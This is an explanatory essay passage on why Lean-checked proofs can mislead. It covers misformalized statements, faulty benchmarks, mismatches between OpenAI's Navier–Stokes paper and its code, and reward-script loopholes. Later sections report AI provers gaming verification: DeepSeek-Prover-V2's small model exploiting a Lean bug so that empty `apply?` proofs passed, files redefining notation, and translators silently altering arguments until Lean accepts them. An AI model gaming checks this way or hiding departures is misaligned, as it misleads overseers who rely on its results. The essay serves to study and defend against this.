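Lean's conventions cause another group of errors. A Lean function must return a value for every input of its type, so mathlib assigns values where mathematicians leave an expression undefined. Any number divided by zero is 0, the real square root of −1 is 0, and for natural numbers 2 − 3 is 0. The conventions are consistent, but they can change what a sentence means. "Some real number *x* satisfies 1/*x* = 0" is false in ordinary mathematics but true in Lean, where *x* = 0 is a solution. The type of a number also matters, since 1/2 × 2 is 1 for rational numbers but 0 for natural numbers, whose division rounds down. If the problem leaves the type open, Lean may infer it from the answer the solver fills in.

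A theorem of the form "if *P* then *Q*" is vacuously true when nothing satisfies *P*. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a case from CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems. An early version defined *N* as the smallest period of a sequence by requiring that no smaller number be a period. But in the Lean definition every sequence has period 0, so no positive *N* could meet the requirement, and a prover could derive any conclusion from the hypotheses.

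A formal statement can look normal even when its quantifiers are wrong. Erdős Problem 944 is the question of whether graphs with certain colouring properties exist for every *k* ≥ 4 and *r* ≥ 1, where *k* is the number of colours needed. The first Lean version fixed the set of vertices before stating that the graph exists, so it required *every* set of vertices to have such a graph, which is impossible for a set with only one vertex.

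Errors in definitions are the hardest to see, because the theorem that uses the definition can look correct. *Formal Conjectures* once defined a polynomial with odd coefficients as one whose *i*-th coefficient is odd for every *i*. In mathlib a polynomial has a coefficient for every *i*, and those above its degree are zero, which is even, so no polynomial met the definition. A correct library definition can also be wrong for the problem. For Erdős Problem 274, about dividing a group into non-overlapping pieces, contributors used mathlib's general notion of a partition. Applied to subgroups, that notion requires the parts to generate the whole group by multiplication, but the problem requires every element of the group to be in one of the parts.

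The contributors have fixed 291 misformalizations and sorted them by cause.

| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| Misrepresenting the source, for example by a wrong quantifier or a dropped hypothesis | 140 |
| Overlooking how Lean treats a type or operation | 103 |
| Missing a convention that the source leaves unstated | 23 |
| Changes that crept in as later texts repeated the problem | 15 |
| Misreading Lean's notation, such as the scope of brackets | 9 |
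| A mathematical error in the source | 1 |

### Why a search finds the easy version first

Suppose a collection has 1,000 open problems, and the Lean versions of 30 are accidentally too weak. A prover that solves half of the weak ones and 1 per cent of the others will return about 15 proofs of misstatements and 10 proofs of intended theorems. Misstatements make up 3 per cent of the problems but about 60 per cent of the successes. These errors appear early in a search, whereas the errors a fallible grader accepts accumulate late, as the previous section showed. Checking the proof again with another kernel won't reveal a misstatement, because the proof is a valid proof of the formal statement.

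Google DeepMind's Lean prover AlphaProof and similar systems regularly try to prove and disprove the statements in the *Formal Conjectures* collection, and the people who inspect the results mostly find misformalizations. The maintainers now routinely test statements this way. They also inspect any result on an open conjecture by hand before treating the conjecture as settled.

Training can add a second round of selection. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), on a theorem-proving model from the Chinese company Meituan, describes a pipeline in which a model writes several Lean translations of each informal problem. A filter keeps those that compile and that another model judges consistent with the original. The prover then tries a different translation on each attempt, to make a proof more likely. Of the translations that pass the filter, the easiest is the most likely to enter the training data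 with a proof, and a translation that has lost a condition is often the easiest. The filter is meant to prevent this, but it can make mistakes, and selecting for provable translations can favor the faulty ones it misses.

### Erdős problems solved in an unintended form

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects Paul Erdős's problems. Erdős sometimes stated them ambiguously, and Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each. Systems that search through all the problems have tested his interpretations thoroughly.

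In late November 2025 Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, proved Erdős Problem 124 in Lean on its own. When Nguyễn (2025) opened a discussion of the result, *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, Buzzard asked that someone first confirm the formal statement, since DeepMind's version seemed to have a problem. That version did contain an unintended extra hypothesis, but Aristotle's proof did not use it. The more important flaw was in the source. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao, who explained that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis, and that without it the problem follows from a known result called Brown's criterion. Nobody had noticed this until Aristotle found the argument within hours. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list the case as a misformalization, but the proof did establish what the website asked. It doesn't settle the harder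 problem that Erdős seems to have intended.

Problem 728 had a similar flaw. For positive constants ε and *C*, it asks for whole numbers *a*, *b* and *n* such that *a*!*b*! divides *n*!(*a* + *b* − *n*)!, with *a* and *b* both larger than ε*n* and *a* + *b* larger than *n* + *C* log *n*. Taken literally, *a* = *b* = *n* is a solution for any ε below 1 once *n* is large enough, because *a*!*b*! and *n*!(*a* + *b* − *n*)! are then equal. The corrected Lean statement rules this out for large *n* by requiring *a* + *b* to stay below *n* + *C*′ log *n* for a second constant *C*′. It also considers only small ε. GPT-5.2 Pro, an OpenAI model, and Aristotle solved the corrected problem, with a formal proof dated 6 January 2026. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), it was the first recognized Erdős problem that AI had solved autonomously without anyone finding an earlier solution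 in the literature.

A missing symbol changed the meaning of Problem 918. The problem is to find a graph with ℵ₂ vertices that needs ℵ₂ colours to keep neighbours from sharing one, while every subgraph with ℵ₁ vertices needs at most ℵ₀ (ℵ₀, ℵ₁ and ℵ₂ are the three smallest infinite sizes). Erdős and András Hajnal wrote "≤ ℵ₀" in 1968, but Erdős left out the "≤" in a 1969 paper, so "at most ℵ₀" became "exactly ℵ₀". No graph meets that condition if subgraphs may leave out edges, because a subgraph with no edges needs only one colour. Commenters on the website pointed this out, and AlphaProof found a trivial solution even for subgraphs that keep all the edges between their vertices. The contributors then restored the original wording.

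### Errors in formal benchmarks

AI developers measure their provers on benchmarks, which are sets of formal statements with a published score for each system. Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five Lean benchmarks, in 13 overlapping versions with 10,318 statements in total. Their programs searched for warning signs, such as a division with no guarantee that the divisor is nonzero, and tried to find counterexamples or contradictory hypotheses. Most of the 4,833 findings are only warnings, and the same fault can appear several times because the versions overlap. For 398 findings, the programs supplied a proof that something was wrong. Half of these, 199, are axioms declared in ProverBench that a prover could cite instead of proving anything. In 79 cases, the programs found concrete values for which the theorem is false.

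Such faults can lower or raise scores. The researchers corrected 20 unprovable statements by hand and ran two provers on both versions. Neither prover solved any of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected statements and the other solved two. Weak statements instead raise scores, and the provers' pass rates fell when the researchers replaced weakened statements in another benchmark, ProofNet, with corrected ones. A benchmark that contains both kinds of fault can therefore have a plausible overall score because the errors offset each other.

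An audit of 100 statements from *Formal Conjectures*, none of them open problems, found 14 that did not match their sources. Seven differed slightly but were at least as hard as the originals, four were unprovable, and three were weaker than intended. A 3% rate of weaker statements is tolerable in an average, but it would be serious in a search for solutions to open problems, where genuine successes may be rarer than that. Nobody has shown that the rate is the same for open problems.

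### How people test a statement

Some tests need no judgment, such as having Lean search for a counterexample or try to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses. These tests would catch Buzzard's false version of Fermat's Last Theorem and the impossible period in CombiBench, but not a consistent, true statement that differs from the intended theorem.

Language models can compare the Lean version with the informal one. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tried this on 92 problems with labelled errors, asking separately about each of six types of error. GPT-5.2 found 91 per cent of the errors, but only 24 per cent of its alarms were correct, so a reviewer would have to check about four alarms for each real error. The models did best on wrong definitions and missing conditions, where the two texts visibly differ, and worst on subtle mistranslations. The share of false alarms would probably be higher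 in an ordinary library, where errors are rarer than in these problems, which were chosen for their known errors. Newer models may well do better.

In a variant called back-translation, one model translates the Lean statement back into English without seeing the original, and a person or another model compares the two English versions. This helps readers who don't know Lean. But a model can recognize a famous theorem and write its usual wording instead of what the code means. For example, given Buzzard's two lines, it might return Fermat's Last Theorem.

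Sanity lemmas are easy facts that should hold if a definition is right. Whoever adds the definition also proves some of them. For polynomials with odd coefficients, a natural lemma is that *x* + 1 is such a polynomial. This is false under the faulty definition, so trying to prove it would have exposed the error at once. Such lemmas and other basic facts about definitions make up 36 per cent of *Formal Conjectures*. Contributors also state solved cases next to open ones. For instance, a conjecture about Hadamard matrices of size 4*k* can be listed with the known cases up to *k* = 166, and disproving one of those would reveal a faulty definition.

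Expert reading remains the final test. A reviewer who knows both Lean and the relevant mathematics must approve every contribution to *Formal Conjectures*, and outside specialists audited the first release. The 14 mismatches in 100 statements remained after these checks. Experts can also raise false alarms. Ammanamanchi and colleagues illustrate missing hypotheses with a textbook exercise about a linear map *T* on a finite-dimensional space *V*, whose Lean version omits "finite-dimensional". The exercise asks for a subspace that intersects the null space of *T* only in zero and whose image under *T* is the whole range of *T*. They call the missing condition essential, but with the axiom of choice such a subspace exists in every vector space. The Lean statement is therefore more general than the exercise, and proving it would also prove the exercise.

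### Agreeing on the statement in advance

A prover cannot exploit its own mistranslation if someone else wrote the statement beforehand. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (December 2025), Rute proposed that Lean users prepare such target statements for many open problems, and warned that a target could itself be wrong. He named two existing collections that came close to this, *Formal Conjectures* and a collection of the Millennium Prize Problems.

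Less than a week later, in a thread that Freeman (2026) started, *Budden's claims about Navier Stokes*, two Lean users showed that the Navier–Stokes statement in the second collection was broken. The problem asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions or whether some solutions break down. Tomas Skrivan noticed that the Lean version of "a smooth solution exists" required the solution's lifetime to equal infinity, although the code declared the lifetime to be a real number. No real number is infinite, so this alternative was false for every flow. The breakdown alternative was also false. The statement allowed each solution its own region of space, and the equations hold trivially on an empty region, so for any solution there was another that lasted longer. The file gave a default region, which its author had apparently mistaken for a fixed one. Within four hours Mirek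 Olšák posted a complete Lean "solution" that refuted both alternatives.

Rute did not expect such a trick to fool anyone for a Millennium problem, because so many people would examine the file. He worried more about minor theorems that get less scrutiny. Timothy Chow had made the related point in the December discussion that a lemma in a preprint has no agreed formal statement, so a referee has to compare the Lean theorem with the prose version.

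Formal statements written before their proofs have since proved useful. In 2026, formal proofs of statements already in *Formal Conjectures* confirmed a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture about polynomial maps and a solution to the Hopf problem of whether the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure. OpenAI reused the collection's Navier–Stokes statement for its own result.

### The dispute over Connes's rigidity conjecture

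Definitions matter even more when the theorem is about objects that few people can picture. In 1982 Alain Connes made a conjecture about groups that are ICC and have Kazhdan's property (T). A group is ICC if every element except the identity has infinitely many conjugates, and property (T) is a strong form of rigidity. Every group has a group von Neumann algebra, an algebra of operators whose construction usually loses much of the information about the group. Connes conjectured that no information is lost when the group has both properties, so that two such groups with the same algebra must be the same group.

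On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced a counterexample found by one of its models. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the model also formalized the argument in Lean. *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity* (Zhou, 2026) explains the idea. Each group in the counterexample combines a fixed group *H* with a commutative group on which *H* acts. Each group's algebra depends on the commutative part only through a space of points with probabilities attached and the way *H* moves those points. Two different commutative groups can give the same space, much as the whole numbers modulo 4 and pairs of bits both have four members but add differently. In OpenAI's basic pair, one commutative group contains elements of order four and the other does not. Since *H* has no elements of finite order except the identity, the combined groups differ in the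 same way, although their algebras agree.

A paper by Nielsen in August disputed that OpenAI's groups have both properties the conjecture requires. A Lean proof can answer this objection only if it defines those properties correctly. If its definition of property (T) were so loose that every group satisfied it, the theorem would follow from Connes's own work in the 1970s, and the proof would not answer Nielsen's objection. Connes showed that all countable ICC groups of another type, the amenable ones, have the same von Neumann algebra, even though many of these groups are not isomorphic.

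Zhou describes OpenAI's construction as an infinite family of different groups with both properties, contrary to Nielsen's objection, but proves the properties only for another pair of groups. Zhou found this independent counterexample mainly with AI systems, used Lean to check selected parts, and had a preliminary manuscript by 27 July. A paper on Anthropic's website, *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*, gives a further explicit pair. The reference site MathWorld treats OpenAI's family as valid and draws further conclusions from it. The conjecture therefore seems false even if Nielsen is right about OpenAI's groups. Confidence in this comes mostly from separate arguments that specialists can read. Formal checking of Zhou's example is still partial. *Lean Pool* (2026), an archive of formalized mathematics, lists the formalization as conditional,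 meaning that it assumes some of the needed results.

### Statements too long to read

A Lean expert can usually check a short statement quickly if mathlib already has the definitions, but for frontier mathematics it often does not. Xena describes a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a Millennium problem in geometry, that depends on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond mathlib. Mathlib lacks some of the concepts needed to state the conjecture, including the cycle class map, so the contributors had to build them first.

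The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The statement is in Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. The file containing it imports over 250,000 lines from more than 900 other files, and about 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that determine what the statement means. These include definitions of all 26 sporadic groups, the exceptions that fit no general pattern. Mathlib still lacks most of these groups. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions in Tau Ceti carefully.

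Buzzard considers Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct. If a slip in the code had replaced one sporadic group with something else, the real group would be missing from the list. The claim that every finite simple group is on the list would then be false, and a sound kernel would not accept a proof of it. The argument is weaker against errors that make the theorem easier to prove. A list with extra entries would still contain every simple group, and too narrow a definition of "simple" would leave fewer groups to classify. Somebody still has to read those definitions, or at least prove enough sanity lemmas about them.

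## What a checked proof shows about the written paper

If a formal statement expresses the intended theorem and a sound kernel has accepted a proof of it, then the theorem is true as long as the axioms are. But mathematicians mostly read the paper, and the kernel has checked only the code. How much of the paper the check covers depends on how closely the code follows the paper.

### Translations that change the argument

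In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) distinguish two tasks that are both called autoformalization. In the easier one, an AI system gets a correct formal statement and a written proof, and has to produce Lean code that proves the statement. It succeeds if Lean accepts the code without `sorry` or extra axioms. In the harder one, which is the only one that tests the written proof, the system has to translate a whole text so that every definition, lemma and proof keeps its meaning.

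They illustrate this with the polynomial *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1, which is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that relies on the factorization (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and the claim that both factors are nonnegative. Both are wrong, since the product is −1 at *x* = 0, where the polynomial is 1, and *x* − 1 is negative for every *x* below 1. When they asked the model to write this argument in Lean, it returned code based on the correct factorization, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted it. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the code would think the wrong proof had passed.

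In another example, the written proof correctly shows that tr(*A*²), the sum of the diagonal entries of *A*², is never negative for a real symmetric matrix *A*. It changes the basis to make *A* diagonal, so that tr(*A*²) becomes the sum of the squares of the eigenvalues of *A*. The model's Lean proof skips the change of basis and uses symmetry to write tr(*A*²) as the sum of the squares of all the entries of *A*. Both arguments are valid, but Lean has not checked that changing the basis does not change the trace, and the written proof depends on that step.

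These systems naturally produce such changes. The system writes a candidate proof, Lean checks it, and the system revises it until Lean accepts it. Nothing in this loop compares the candidate with the original argument. If a step in the paper is false, a faithful translation of it cannot pass, so the system can succeed only by departing from the text. Reporting each departure would help referees find such errors, but a system that reports only success hides the ones it has repaired.

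### The Navier–Stokes theorem that OpenAI formalized

The main case in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* is a paper that OpenAI published on 8 September 2026 together with Lean code. It concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for a viscous fluid with velocity *u* and pressure *p*, in the form

∂ₜ*u* + (*u* · ∇)*u* + ∇*p* = Δ*u* + *f*, ∇ · *u* = 0

The term *f* is an external force. OpenAI proved that for some smooth force, a fluid that starts at rest reaches unbounded velocity in finite time while its kinetic energy stays bounded.

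The Clay Mathematics Institute offers its million-dollar Navier-Stokes prize for a proof of any of four statements. Under statements A and B, smooth solutions always exist when the force *f* is zero, in the whole of space for A and in a periodic setting for B. Under statements C and D, there is some smooth starting velocity and some smooth force for which no smooth solution lasts forever. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* quotes OpenAI as saying it has established both C and D.

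The problem most experts had in mind has no force, and it is still open. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that three mathematicians proved within two weeks of the announcement that the blowup disappears if the force is removed. The force matters because anyone can pick a flow that blows up and let the force *f* be whatever balances the equation. The hard part is keeping *f* smooth at the moment of blowup. Lei and Ren (2026) explain in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* and its sequel, *Part II*, that OpenAI's proof does this by starting from a flow that would need a singular force, then adding rapidly oscillating pulses whose average effect cancels the singular part.

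### Where the paper and the code differ

Lemma 8.6 of OpenAI's paper is about functions on a torus, which is a square with its opposite edges joined. An operator *N* differentiates such a function in the fixed direction (√2 − 1, 1), and the lemma bounds the result of undoing *N*. Write ‖*F*‖_*r* for the largest absolute value that *F* and its derivatives up to order *r* take. For a smooth *F* with average zero, the two versions are

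paper: ‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖_*m* ≤ *C*_*m* ‖*F*‖_(*m*+4)

Lean: ‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖_*m* ≤ *K*_*m* ‖*F*‖_(*m*+5)

The paper's theorem therefore requires four more derivatives of *F* than it controls in the result, and the Lean theorem requires five. Including another derivative can only make the right-hand side larger, so the Lean version is weaker and does not imply the written one. Bastounis and colleagues found the same extra derivative in several related Lean theorems.

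The difference comes from a choice in the proof about how fast the terms of a sum should shrink. *F* is a sum of waves, each with a frequency *k* that is a pair of whole numbers. Undoing *N* divides each wave's coefficient by a number that can be as small as a constant times 1/|*k*|, so it can multiply the coefficient by a constant times |*k*|. Taking *m* derivatives can multiply it by a further |*k*|^*m*, up to a constant. If *F* has *m* + 4 bounded derivatives, its coefficients shrink at least as fast as |*k*|^−(*m*+4). This leaves terms of order |*k*|^−3, and their sum over all pairs of whole numbers is finite. The Lean proof instead leaves terms of order |*k*|^−4, so it needs one more derivative.

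This mismatch seems harmless. Assuming the bound on the small divisors, the calculation above proves the four-derivative version, and the Lean proof reaches the final theorem without that version. Since *F* is smooth, it has derivatives of every order.

The other mismatch is harder to judge. Statement C rules out every lasting smooth solution, so OpenAI has to prove uniqueness as well as construct a solution that blows up. Lemma 10.5 proves uniqueness by showing that the difference *w* between two solutions' velocities is zero. As part of that proof, the paper bounds an integral involving the pressure difference near the edge of a large ball. The Lean code bounds the same integral by a different expression, which also depends on the gradient of *w*, and neither bound follows readily from the other. The Lean bound is stronger in one respect, since it holds at every time and the written one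 only at almost every time.

The paper and the Lean proof also use different methods. The paper cites a theorem about Riesz transforms, operators that help recover the pressure from the velocity, on the space *L*^(3/2). The Lean proof needs only the corresponding fact for *L*², which is much easier to prove. This looks more like a way to avoid formalizing the cited theorem than a way to fix an error.

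Uniqueness implies that *w* is zero, so both sides of the paper's inequality are zero and the inequality holds. But the paper uses the inequality to prove uniqueness. If the derivation of the inequality had a gap, the fact that the inequality is true would not make the written proof valid.

Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra about their concern with each passage, and it described the mismatch after about three minutes. These were leading questions, but the researchers also compared the paper and the code by hand. They expect to find more mismatches in this paper and in OpenAI's companion paper on the Euler equations for frictionless fluids, though they have looked at the companion paper only briefly.

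### What follows for the written proof

Bastounis and colleagues show that Lean did not check these two written estimates, so anyone who wants to reuse them has to check them separately. None of this shows an error in OpenAI's paper, and they expressly make no claim about whether its proof is correct. They accept that the Lean theorem stands. They conclude that papers with autoformalized proofs need the same peer review as others.

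Formal checking can give some confidence in the written argument, so as a general rule their abstract is too pessimistic in saying that it "may offer no confidence". Suppose that 50 of 100 written proofs are valid, and that 30 of the 50 invalid ones have true theorems anyway. A translator that finds a Lean proof of every true theorem will succeed on 80 papers. Of those 80, about 63 per cent have valid written proofs, up from 50 per cent of the original 100, while the share with true theorems rises from 80 to 100 per cent. The share of valid written proofs rises more if the theorems are too hard for the translator to prove alone, because success then requires much of the written argument to be right. If a written lemma and its Lean counterpart have the same statement, the lemma is at least true.

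For Navier–Stokes, the best evidence about the written argument comes from people who have reworked it. Lei and Ren, of Fudan University, wrote their two papers as a readable account of OpenAI's proof and claim no original contribution. In November they followed these with *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (2026), which is more than a hundred pages long and uses two of OpenAI's ideas. This work is good evidence that the plan of OpenAI's proof is sound, but it doesn't establish that every lemma in OpenAI's paper is correct, since Lei and Ren changed parts of the argument, including the model they use to explain the core of the flow.

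Some mathematicians want more from a paper than a guarantee that its theorem is true. Benjamin Friedman, in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), believes results that Lean has verified but regards his belief as basically an appeal to authority. In his view, mathematicians gain knowledge by questioning an argument until they convince themselves. A hidden error in a written proof would mislead them even if the theorem were true, because they would learn a method that doesn't work.

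### Is faithful translation harder than the halting problem?

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI system can translate mathematics faithfully in every case. They say this is even harder than the halting problem, which is to decide, for any given program, whether it will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem.

Their example is an imaginary textbook that lists polynomials with integer coefficients. The author picks one of them, *p*, and defines *n* as the least natural number for which *p*(*n*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ. The author then sets *r* = 1/(*n* + 1) and remarks that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1. The algebra is trivial, but *r* exists only if such an *n* exists. If none does, a translator that preserves meaning should refuse to translate the passage.

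Deciding whether *n* exists can be extremely hard. Work on Hilbert's tenth problem showed that for every program there is a polynomial *p* such that *p*(*n*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ) = 0 has a solution exactly when the program halts on input *n*. (Nine unknowns are enough.) For such a polynomial, *n* exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input. With an oracle that decides whether a program halts on a given input, one could check inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and would eventually find one on which the program runs forever, if there is one. If there isn't, the search would never end. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no method using the oracle can always decide whether *n* exists. By adding further layers of "for every" and "there is" to the definition, they get an endless sequence of ever harder problems.

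Trying translations until Lean accepts one doesn't solve the problem either. If *p* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *n*, the equation *p* = 0 has the solution *x*₁ = *n*, *x*₂ = 0 for every *n*, so the textbook's *n* does not exist. But one of Lean's functions for the least element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, much as Lean's division by zero returns 0. A translation that uses this function makes *n* = 0 and *r* = 1, and Lean accepts the identity.

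The theorem is a worst-case result. Any translator will fail on some texts of this kind, but such texts may be rare. Similarly, no program can decide whether every arithmetical statement is true, yet people and AI systems regularly prove new ones. The theorem also assumes that the translator must either translate a passage or declare it untranslatable. It doesn't apply to a system that may answer "I can't tell whether *n* exists", and Bastounis and colleagues agree that a trustworthy translator would have to leave some cases open.

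Ordinary papers help a translator more than this textbook does. An author who defines a least number normally shows that there is one, and if the proof is missing, the gap is in the text. Lean has another function, `Nat.find`, that returns a least number only when given a proof that one exists. A translator that uses it turns the author's hidden assumption into an explicit proof requirement. Undecidability does not explain the Navier–Stokes mismatches either, since anyone who compares the two versions of Lemma 8.6 can see that one has a four where the other has a five.

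Experience is a better reason for caution. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 declarations in about 500,000 lines. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users' reactions. Meta reported formalizing 56 per cent of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy could not find a single one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent looked at the algebraic geometry and found that the successes were results already in mathlib. These comments are about individual books, so we can't infer an error rate for all 26 from them. But Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness, mainly with other AI systems, and those checks had missed the errors.

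### The release of 722 papers

The same question applies to the 722 papers, on 372 problems, that OpenAI released on 6 October. OpenAI did not say that Lean had checked them all. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it offers formalizations of "many of the proofs" and promises more as it obtains them. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes a warning from the notes accompanying the papers that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

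How much was formally checked depends on what one counts. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found complete Lean proofs for 42 per cent of the 372 problems, or about 156. In November, Xena reported that around 45 per cent of the 722 papers, or about 325, had at least some Lean code. Of the post's 290 results with code, about 38 have code that does not state the main theorem, which leaves about 252.

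One of the 38 concerns Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960. It says that a ring's multiplicity, a number that measures how singular the ring is, cannot exceed that of a certain kind of larger ring. OpenAI's paper claims to prove this for rings of any dimension and characteristic. The main theorem in the Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement in itself. He suspects that OpenAI published while some formalizations were unfinished. A Mastodon user, theHigherGeometer (2026), believes that the code for a paper on the homotopy hypothesis has the same limitation.

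For the remaining theorems, someone still has to compare the formal statement with the paper and run the code. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the statements match. A month later, Buzzard reported that people had still not checked this systematically, though he had no reason to expect failures. Running the code can also be difficult. Buzzard's own machine ran out of memory when he tried to compile Anthropic's 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem, and he succeeded only after Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

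OpenAI withdrew the three papers affected by the sign error within a day of the release. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. Leech and colleagues counted 14 other papers that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research at this level.

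None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code, but this is only weak evidence that the papers with code contain fewer errors. A single mistake led to all three withdrawals, and about 55 per cent of the papers have no code, so a mistake placed at random would probably fall in one of those. Lean would have rejected a faithful translation of the faulty step. But a system that kept revising its code until Lean accepted it might have corrected the sign there, or found another proof if the theorem was true, and left the error in the published paper.

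## Loopholes between the submitted file and the kernel

So far, "Lean accepted the proof" has meant that the kernel checked a complete proof of the formal statement. In training, the reward also depends on a script that runs Lean on the model's text and converts the messages Lean prints into a 1 or a 0. If the script has a gap, a file that proves nothing can receive a 1, and training gives a model many chances to produce such a file. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes a prover trained by the Chinese company DeepSeek. In each round, the model wrote 32 proofs for each of 256 problems, so the script judged 8,192 files.

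### From the file to the reward

The script first extracts the Lean code from the model's response. This code normally contains the theorem's statement and proof, often preceded by lemmas and definitions that the model has added. A model that writes the statement can change it, for instance by keeping the theorem's name but making its claim trivial.

Lean processes the file from top to bottom, and each command can change how Lean interprets the later ones. A file can introduce new notation, give a symbol another meaning, or declare an assumption that later theorems can use. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) gives an example in which one line before the theorem makes the plus sign on natural numbers mean multiplication. Lean then accepts a proof of 1 + 0 = 0 and displays the theorem in that form. Another command makes Lean stop reading, so a file can contain the correct target theorem in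 a part that Lean never processes.

The kernel checks only the declarations that the elaborator passes on, so it cannot reject a theorem that never reaches it. It also accepts any statement declared as an axiom, because axioms need no proof. The placeholder `sorry` relies on this by using the axiom `sorryAx`, which can prove any statement.

The script therefore has to check separately for unfinished proofs. It can search the file for the word `sorry`, or search Lean's messages for the warning that a proof uses `sorry`. The first method misses placeholders that a tactic inserts during elaboration, and the second works only if Lean always prints the warning.

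The last step is to compare the submitted statement with the target statement. A script that compares only the wording will detect edits to the statement but miss changes to what its symbols mean. If the file passes, the model gets its reward.

Banning placeholders and axioms altogether would disrupt how these systems work. In DeepSeek's pipeline, a large model first writes a sketch in which every intermediate claim ends in `sorry`, and a smaller model then fills the gaps. The search in *LongCat-Flash-Prover* replaces lemmas it has already proved with axioms to save memory. These placeholders and axioms only need to be gone from the finished proof.

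The command `#print axioms` can check this. Here is its output for a proof that is openly unfinished:

```
theorem add_swap (a b : ℕ) : a + b = b + a := by
  sorry

#print axioms add_swap
-- 'add_swap' depends on axioms: [sorryAx]
```

The axiom report covers indirect dependence, so a theorem that cites an unfinished lemma also shows `sorryAx`. This matters for benchmarks, whose statements usually end in `sorry`. Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out that Lean records such a statement as if it had been proved, so a prover could cite it. They recommend the keyword `proof_wanted`, which states a theorem without making it available for use.

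### The DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proofs

DeepSeek published its prover at the end of April 2025. The largest version, with 671 billion parameters, solved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, a set of formal statements from an American undergraduate competition. Under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning", the paper also reported that a version with only 7 billion parameters solved 13 problems that the large one had not. The smaller version did this in a mode without written reasoning. It solved 23 problems in that mode and 11 when it reasoned first. Ren and colleagues noticed that its proofs often used library results about cardinal numbers, which measure the sizes of sets, and took this for a technique the model had discovered.

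The paper included two of these proofs in an appendix. The next day Wang Jingting, who had been trying the model, raised a doubt about them in an online discussion among Lean users (Jiang, Tsoukalas and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-Prover V2*). Both proofs used a tactic called `apply?` and otherwise proved almost nothing. The tactic helps people write proofs by searching the library for theorems that might be useful and printing suggestions. If none of them proves the goal, it inserts a `sorry` so that the user can carry on. Jason Rute added that one of the proofs ignored most of the theorem's assumptions.

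Lean should have printed a warning, and over the next two days Thomas Zhu and others worked out why it had not. DeepSeek used Lean 4.9.0, a version from the previous summer, in which a failed `apply?` could suppress later warnings and errors. The cardinal-number results left a technical detail of the theorem's type undetermined, which caused a second error. Because of this error, Lean did not add the theorem to its records or have the kernel check it. The failed `apply?` suppressed the error message, so the file compiled without printing a warning or error. Huajian Xin, who had worked on the prover's previous version, said that version's script relied on Lean's messages and that the new one probably did too.

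Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, counted three faulty proofs among those published: the two in the appendix and one for miniF2F, a benchmark made up largely of school competition problems. The bug was in the part of Lean that processes files, not in the kernel. Requesting an axiom report would have exposed all three proofs, though on Lean 4.9.0 the command fails instead of producing a report, because no theorem of that name exists. On Lean 4.15.0, a proof with the same pattern is recorded, and the report lists `sorryAx`.

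The large model's results hardly changed. Lean users ran the axiom report on all 439 published miniF2F solutions and found only the one faulty proof. In June, George Tsoukalas, who maintains PutnamBench, checked the large model's 49 proofs with a stricter tool called SafeVerify, and all of them passed. But two of the formal statements were much easier than intended, and the score on the corrected statements was 47.

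According to Jiang and colleagues, DeepSeek later revised its paper to acknowledge that the 7-billion-parameter model had used the bug on several PutnamBench problems, and said that the larger model's output did not show this pattern. One user suspected the larger model as well, because the faulty miniF2F proof had disappeared from the published files and the paper's score in that category had dropped from 18 to 17. But the original paper suggests that the proof came from a pipeline in which a 7-billion-parameter prover filled in sketches. It attributes only two solutions in that half of miniF2F to the larger model, both in a different category, and the rest to this pipeline. The pipeline also fed accepted proofs back into training, so a faulty proof may have helped train later models to use the bug.

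### The same pattern in tree search

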